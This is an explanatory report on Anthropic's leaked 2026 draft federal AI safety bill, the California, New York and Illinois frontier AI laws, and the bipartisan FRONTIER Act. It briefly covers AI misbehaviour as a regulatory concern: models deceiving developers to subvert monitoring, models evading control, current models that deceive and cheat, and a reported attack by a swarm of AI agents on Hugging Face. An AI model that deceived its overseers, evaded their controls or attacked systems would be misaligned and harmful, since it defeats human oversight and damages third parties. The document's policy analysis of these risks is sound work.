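# Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill and its promise to revise it, 2026

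## What happened, and the law it would have changed

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, circulated a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law among offices of the US Congress. Politico published the text on Friday, 16 October. Safety advocates attacked it over the following days, many arguing that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan AI safety bill already before Congress. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic had called the wording of the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and had told lawmakers it would rewrite that part.

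The draft covered frontier models, meaning AI systems at or near the limit of current capability, and the frontier developers that build them. It would have imposed federal duties on those developers, given the government a narrow way to stop a dangerous model, and overridden some of the rules that California, New York and Illinois had already made for them.

### Drafts and bills

Anthropic's text never became a bill because no member of the House or Senate introduced it. Anyone can draft legislation, but an outsider's draft has no standing in Congress until a member takes it up. The member can introduce all of it, copy some sections, or use it as a bargaining text in negotiations over another bill. Once introduced, a bill gets a number, goes to a committee, and must pass both chambers in identical form before it reaches the president.

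Congressional offices still ask outsiders for language, largely because they are short of staff. Federal law caps a House member's staff at 18 permanent employees, who cover everything from farm subsidies to missile defense. Each chamber has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text, but they need a worked-out policy to start from. On frontier AI, the companies and a few advocacy groups have much of the detailed knowledge. Draft text is also more informative than a position paper. A company can favor "independent evaluation" in a blog post without deciding who counts as independent, but when it drafts a bill it has to define the term, name an agency and set a deadline. The drawback is that a company drafting rules for its own industry gets first choice of the definitions.

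### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to make their own rules on a subject. In 2008, for example, California barred slaughterhouses from processing animals that could not walk, including pigs. Federal rules allowed such a pig to be slaughtered if an inspector examined it and passed it. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids states to add to the federal requirements or depart from them, so the Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) that California could not enforce its stricter rule against federally inspected pig slaughterhouses.

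A federal rule of that kind sets a ceiling, so states may not be stricter. The federal minimum wage, by contrast, is a floor, because covered employers must pay at least that much and a state may require more. A weak ceiling lowers the standard in every state that had stricter rules. Congress also chooses which subjects preemption covers. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of what the three state statutes cover.

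### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amendments, which brought the act close to California's law, on 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes much of its substance from the other two laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

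The laws sort companies by computing power and revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York copied this revenue threshold from California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Most duties fall on large developers, but smaller ones must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. The computing threshold is a rough proxy for danger, and Anthropic (2025), in endorsing SB 53,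 called it "an acceptable starting point" that might miss some powerful models.

The central duty is to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how a company looks for catastrophic risks in its models and what it does about them. A large developer has to describe, among other things:

- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and the safeguards it applies on the basis of those assessments;
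- how it protects unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft or tampering;
- how it manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The state requires the company to set its own thresholds and safeguards, publish them and comply with them, so a company that breaks its published policy violates the law. With each new model, the company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them.

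Incident reporting is the second main duty. New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

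Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet caused harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Deadlines for other incidents vary by state, as do the rules on audits and fines.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
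| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Source | Cooley; Anthropic; Morrison Foerster | New York State Senate; Morrison Foerster | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |

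For the Illinois audit, a large developer must hire a third party each year that has demonstrated competence, including experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit can show that a company followed its framework, but not that the framework was any good. Nobody has to certify a model as safe before its release.

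Even an audit requirement like this one was hard to get through a state legislature. New York at first passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks "featuring heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, giving the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

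The fines are small for the companies that face them. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. Morrison Foerster noted that New York's maximum fines were ten times as high before Hochul's amendments, at $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat offense. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general enforces the penalties, and neither act gives private citizens a right to sue.

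Both of those acts also allow for a federal law. New York's regulator may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's rule if the federal one is equivalent or stricter. Illinois accepts federal compliance for the whole act, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits. So if Congress matched the states, a developer could avoid much of the duplicate work without preemption. A preemption clause would matter more where the federal rules are weaker than the state ones, because the state would otherwise keep enforcing its own. Illinois's SB 315 similarly preempts city and county rules by reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state.

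### Where the 50 people and the $1 billion come from

All of these duties hang on one term. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will contribute materially to either of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of the following:

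- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or engage without such oversight in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in a similar form in public sources, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model made no material contribution. Under the New York and Illinois acts, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The single-incident rule narrows the definition further, so a model that helped many separate criminals who each hurt a few people might never meet it, however many people were hurt in total.

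The earlier version of SB 53 that the Assembly committee analyzed set the threshold at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* explained that New York's original bill used a similar threshold for "critical harm", 100 or more people or at least $1 billion. California's final text lowered the number of people to 50, New York adopted the California definition in its March 2026 amendments, and Illinois repeated it in July.

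The state laws use these numbers to define what a company must assess, write about and report. Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could block a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A threshold that is fairly generous as a trigger for paperwork can be hard to meet as a condition for blocking a model, because the government would have to show in advance that harm on that scale was coming.

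### What the federal government had instead

No federal statute on frontier AI safety was in force when the draft leaked, and state laws had effects well beyond those states' borders. Lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois account for roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three states' statutes as "essentially a national framework".

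President Trump had tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Justice Department later intervened in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). But an executive order cannot by itself strike down a state statute. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, so the wording of a federal bill mattered greatly to both sides.

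The executive branch relied on voluntary arrangements for frontier models themselves. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a scheme through which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. It expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters that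 it was only "a start".

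## What Anthropic had asked lawmakers for, 2024 to September 2026

Anthropic had been lobbying on AI safety bills for more than two years when the draft leaked, and critics judged the draft against that record. Critics and Amodei interpret the record differently, starting with Anthropic's lobbying on a California bill from 2024.

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was California's first attempt to regulate frontier models. Its July 2024 version would have required a developer to write and follow a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and specify when the developer would shut a model down. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The attorney general could have sued over an inadequate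 protocol before anyone was harmed.

In a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It mainly asked them to replace most of this enforcement before harm with liability after harm. A company would still publish a protocol but would decide its contents itself. If its model then contributed to a catastrophe, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop a rule that made operators of large computing clusters identify their customers, and narrow the whistleblower protections. It argued that the industry was still working out how to prevent catastrophes, so the state should punish companies for causing them and leave the precautions to the companies.

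Some safety advocates replied that liability works worst for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $300 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a $300 billion disaster than a $10 billion one. Compensation also comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Under Anthropic's proposal, judges with no expertise in AI testing would have had to decide whether a protocol was good enough.

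In August, lawmakers made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, removing the Frontier Model Division and narrowing the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding "we are not certain of this", according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). In the same letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill gave companies "real incentives" to foresee risks, but complained that the provisions on auditing and on the state's Government Operations Agency still allowed some enforcement before harm.

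Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said it had "magnified the conversation" about AI threats, but objected that it selected models by cost and computing power instead of by the risks of their use. Anthropic's main complaint, by contrast, concerned enforcement.

In early December 2026, Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic's policy record in a long post on X, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) translated in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). By his account, Anthropic concluded early on that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and every large company hated it. (Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large.) He said he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, wrote several alternative designs and most of the letter proposing amendments,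 and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. The other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic then published its cautious letter of support, and Amodei called the governor to repeat the message. He thinks safety advocates misread the politics and, by pushing too strong a bill, inadvertently helped build the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026.

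The veto supports part of this account, since Newsom was unlikely to sign the original bill if he would not sign the softened one. But political tactics do not explain all of Anthropic's requests, because the company also defended them on their merits. When it endorsed California's next bill a year later, Anthropic was still criticizing the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. So the critics were right that Anthropic had wanted a less interventionist law in 2024. Whether that was a mistake depends on how well anyone could have written testing rules at the time.

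### State laws and the fight over a freeze

California's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, becoming the first large AI company to do so, as KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported. Anthropic argued that as models grew more powerful, companies might cut back their voluntary safety work and publish less to keep up with rivals, and that a legal duty would hold all of them to the same minimum. By its own account, Anthropic already published most of what the bill required, so the duty would change little for it. It also asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. It said it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", and any federal bill it wrote would need a preemption clause to put that preference into law.

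Some advocates later called SB 53 watered down and blamed Anthropic for settling for it. Amodei replied in the December post that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill. He wrote that the bill's drafters then had to make concessions so that at least one other large company would stay neutral. He did not say what the stronger draft contained, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up.

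Anthropic also fought federal attempts to stop states from passing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have frozen the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the freeze in a *New York Times* op-ed in June, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Further attempts to override state laws followed. According to 凤凰网's translation, Amodei wrote that Anthropic put substantial resources into fighting them, mostly in private, and funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against strict state rules on AI.

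Anthropic opposed a freeze on state AI rules, but it also lobbied for a federal transparency standard during the same period. It objected to Congress removing state rules without replacing them.

In 2026 Anthropic supported stronger state bills. Amodei says it helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and played a key part in Illinois. He calls the Illinois law, which requires a yearly outside audit, the strongest in the country. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, confirms that Anthropic endorsed the Illinois bill before the legislature passed it in May. OpenAI did too, so by then support for an audit requirement no longer set Anthropic apart from its main rival. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, but he did not name the bills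 or say what happened to them.

### The Advanced AI Framework, June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal that the draft bill later put into legislative language, according to the company. Amodei explained the change of position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same day. He argued that transparency had been the right first step because it would produce the evidence for well-aimed laws later. He now thought that the evidence had arrived, chiefly from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. He argued that frontier models, like aircraft, should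 undergo testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fell short. He later said that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support such a power, and that nobody had pressed it to.

The Framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales. The Next Web estimated that the rules would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

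These companies would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. They would publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. With each major release, they would publish a system card describing the model's abilities and test results. Every six months, they would publish a risk report covering all their publicly available models and any substantially riskier ones they used only internally. An outsider should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk from the report as someone with all the company's information.

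Anthropic also proposed requiring companies to protect their model weights against outsiders and their own staff, and to hire testers to try to break in. A second part of the Framework covered preparing society for biological and cyber attacks, for example through disease surveillance and stockpiles.

#### Outside evaluators

Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to start regularly engaging at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the company. It would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, question the company and publish a review. In the review, the evaluator would state whether it disagreed with the company's main claims, especially those about how dangerous the company's models were. This would go further than the Illinois compliance audit, because the evaluator could report that a model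 was too dangerous even if the company had followed every rule.

Since the developer would normally choose its own evaluator, it could look for a lenient one. Anthropic called this "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes were high. The Framework recommends "exploring" a licensing system for evaluators and leaves open whether the government should eventually do the evaluations itself.

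#### The power to block a model

Anthropic made firm recommendations on some kinds of enforcement: fines that rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, a ban on misleading statements about safety, and protection for whistleblowers. On stopping a model, it offered "a range of options". In the main one, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

- the company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
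- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly;
- the company's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In the first three situations, the government could act on a failure of process without proof that a catastrophe was likely. But the scheme was looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests, because an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers, while no model would need government approval before release.

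Anthropic also listed several possible limits on the agency. Lawmakers could require it to go to court for every remedy, perhaps with a temporary order in an emergency. They could also bar it from relying on its own assessment of the risk, so that it could act only on the four listed grounds. Anthropic said that lawmakers could mix and match these remedies and safeguards. The Framework therefore allowed for either an agency that could halt releases on its own authority or one that had to win a lawsuit first, and it left that choice, the most contested in the Framework, to whoever turned it into a bill.

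#### The condition for preemption

Anthropic wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacted a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, preemption should cover only the functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Anthropic also wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states, and it said compliance with the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. States would stay free to regulate child safety and consumer protection, among other subjects.

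The condition measures a federal law against Anthropic's own proposals, so the law would not have to match the strictest state rule. The Framework would give companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does, so a federal law could meet Anthropic's condition and still replace the 72-hour deadlines of New York and Illinois with a longer one. The Framework is stricter than New York and Illinois on the theft of model weights, which a company would have to report even if nobody had been hurt.

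The document also doesn't make clear what the "strongest measures" are, since it offers several versions of the blocking power. It could mean that Congress could preempt state law only if it let an agency stop a model directly, or that any version on the list would be enough.

Quartz contrasted the proposal with the voluntary scheme in President Trump's June order. Anthropic also had business reasons to care about its public image that summer. It was preparing to go public and was fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk.

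### "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026

Three months later, Amodei had concluded that testing and blocking were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he urged companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He called this pacing and said it did not mean halting training or technical progress.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He wrote that if this continued unchecked, AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet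 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei had seen little value in earlier calls for a pause, such as the open letter of 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers ahead. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviors directly. He argued that an extra year or two of this research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

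His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access like that of employees. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since rivals that agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust law.
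3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. Anthropic said it was giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and was in early talks with other organizations. This went beyond its June proposal. The Framework's evaluator would review reports and test models at intervals, whereas an embedded team could watch a model being trained and check whether the company was keeping to a promised pace. Amodei compared the arrangement to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks.

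Congressional offices had the draft at about the same time. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had turned the Framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see it as a bill, and had shared the text with a small number of offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted his statement in full and criticized Anthropic for offering such a text "as late as September". Amodei's December post likewise said that the pacing essay came out while the bill was being drafted. The exact date when Anthropic first shared the draft is not public, but it was between the Framework's release in June and the leak on 16 October. Cimino said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas in the pacing essay were so new that the company was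 still working out whether, and how, to write them into law.

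## The FRONTIER Act, June and July 2026

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, had been in Congress for almost three months when Anthropic's draft leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft "much weaker" than the Act, chiefly because it did not license evaluators and made it harder to stop a dangerous model than the Act did. The Act began in June 2026 as part of a much longer proposal.

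### The June discussion draft

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before formally introducing it, and two more members from each party supported the release, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft also covered AI in schools, the sharing of information about cyber threats, and advance notice of mass layoffs in which AI played a substantial part.

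The draft was a compromise between Obernolte, who wanted preemption of state AI laws, and Trahan, who had favored more oversight of AI. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. He had backed the 2025 freeze on state laws, but this time he accepted real duties for developers. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill.

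Most of those duties came from the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the texts and found that the draft closely followed California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The main addition was a system of licensed outside evaluators, who would judge every six months whether a large developer's precautions were adequate. The Illinois compliance audit does not assess adequacy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government testing body, would run the system with $100 million a year.

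In return, states would be unable for three years to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people and businesses used AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a document from Trahan's office listing some of the laws the draft would preempt, including California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The office described the three state frontier laws as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

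### What changed by July

On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors had separated the frontier safety part from the longer draft and rewritten much of that part. The table compares the June version with the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

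| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who needs a licensed evaluator | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deceiving the developer counts as an incident | No | Yes, if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk |
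| Stopping a model | Attorneys general may seek injunctions against violations | The same, plus emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting violations of federal AI law | None |
| Preemption | Any law "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Three subjects connected with catastrophic risk, with no expiry date |

The dropped whistleblower section would have added little to state law, which already protected employees who reported violations. It would not have protected employees who reported a grave danger unless someone had also broken the law, which Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, had called a serious defect of the June draft.

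### Who the bill covers and what they must disclose

The bill sorts developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

- A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, covering its intended uses and risk assessments, and report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary.
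- A *large* frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor each year to check that it has done so, and register with the Under Secretary. It must normally also send in a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.
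- A *very large* frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must retain a licensed evaluator as well.

The spending test exempts some companies that state laws cover. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit under Illinois law, but the federal bill would require neither.

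The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same single-incident requirement, which the June draft had left out. The bill is stricter on incidents than New York and Illinois because it counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control even if nobody gets hurt. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, and must tell the police within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk.

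Companies write their own frameworks under the state laws, so, as Bullock points out, xAI can satisfy California's law with a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them at least once a year. The agency would have to publish each proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, but it could raise the requirements without a new law from Congress.

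The Under Secretary may raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

### Licensed evaluators

The bill calls the evaluators independent verification organizations. To get a license, an applicant submits a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date and prescribe corrections, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary may grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

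The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's license if the evaluator stops following its plan, loses its independence or relies on methods that technology has made obsolete. An evaluator also loses its license if a model it verified proves to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule is the bill's main answer to evaluator shopping, a danger that Bullock also sees in the Illinois audit. Very large developers would still choose and pay their evaluators, but a lenient evaluator would risk losing its license.

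Evaluators would apply a single standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This cost-benefit test can permit a great deal of danger. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. An evaluator who multiplied the figures would put the expected loss at $50 billion and pass the model. The bill does not specify how to weigh deaths against economic gains, or who should estimate the benefits.

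The evaluator gets access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and it also evaluates models that the company uses only internally. It reports at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to tell the evaluator what it will do about any recommendations, and the evaluator has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The company must publish a redacted version of the original report within 30 days. If new evidence undermines an earlier favorable finding, the evaluator has seven days to report it.

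Bullock had complained that the June draft did not make clear what would happen if an evaluator found a company's precautions inadequate. The July text only partly fixes this. A company could be fined up to $1 million a day for ignoring the evaluator's requests for access or failing to answer the evaluator's report. No clause directly fines a company that answers on time but declines to make the correction. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and much would depend on what they required.

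The start date is also uncertain, because the duty to retain an evaluator begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can also act without a referral. The procedure has four stages:

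1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts no more than 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the Commerce Department itself conducts. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and must decide within 30 days of the request.
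3. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order, so a developer could have to withdraw a product for up to 45 days before a judge considered the evidence. The court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a judge would have to uphold a reasonable order even if they would have decided differently.

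The trigger is easier to meet than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a risk of mass harm, not the harm itself. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists now qualifies even if the harm is some way off, though a court might read the phrase more strictly.

An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Breaches of the reporting duties would carry fines of up to $1 million a day, which the US attorney general or any state attorney general who had opted in could seek in court.

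All this depends on a Secretary willing to act. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and the final decision does not require the Under Secretary's agreement. Bullock noted in his article on the June draft that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

The section would also prohibit federal officials, including the president, from using any other legal power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June, with no such law in place, the Trump administration had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticized the lack of due process for Anthropic and the use of powers never designed for AI. The FRONTIER Act would have given a company in that position a hearing and a deadline,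 though officials might still have used export controls by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

### The state laws it would override

The July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for public disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations of that risk, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the clause targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules on protecting minors and on the use of AI, and their control over what state agencies buy.

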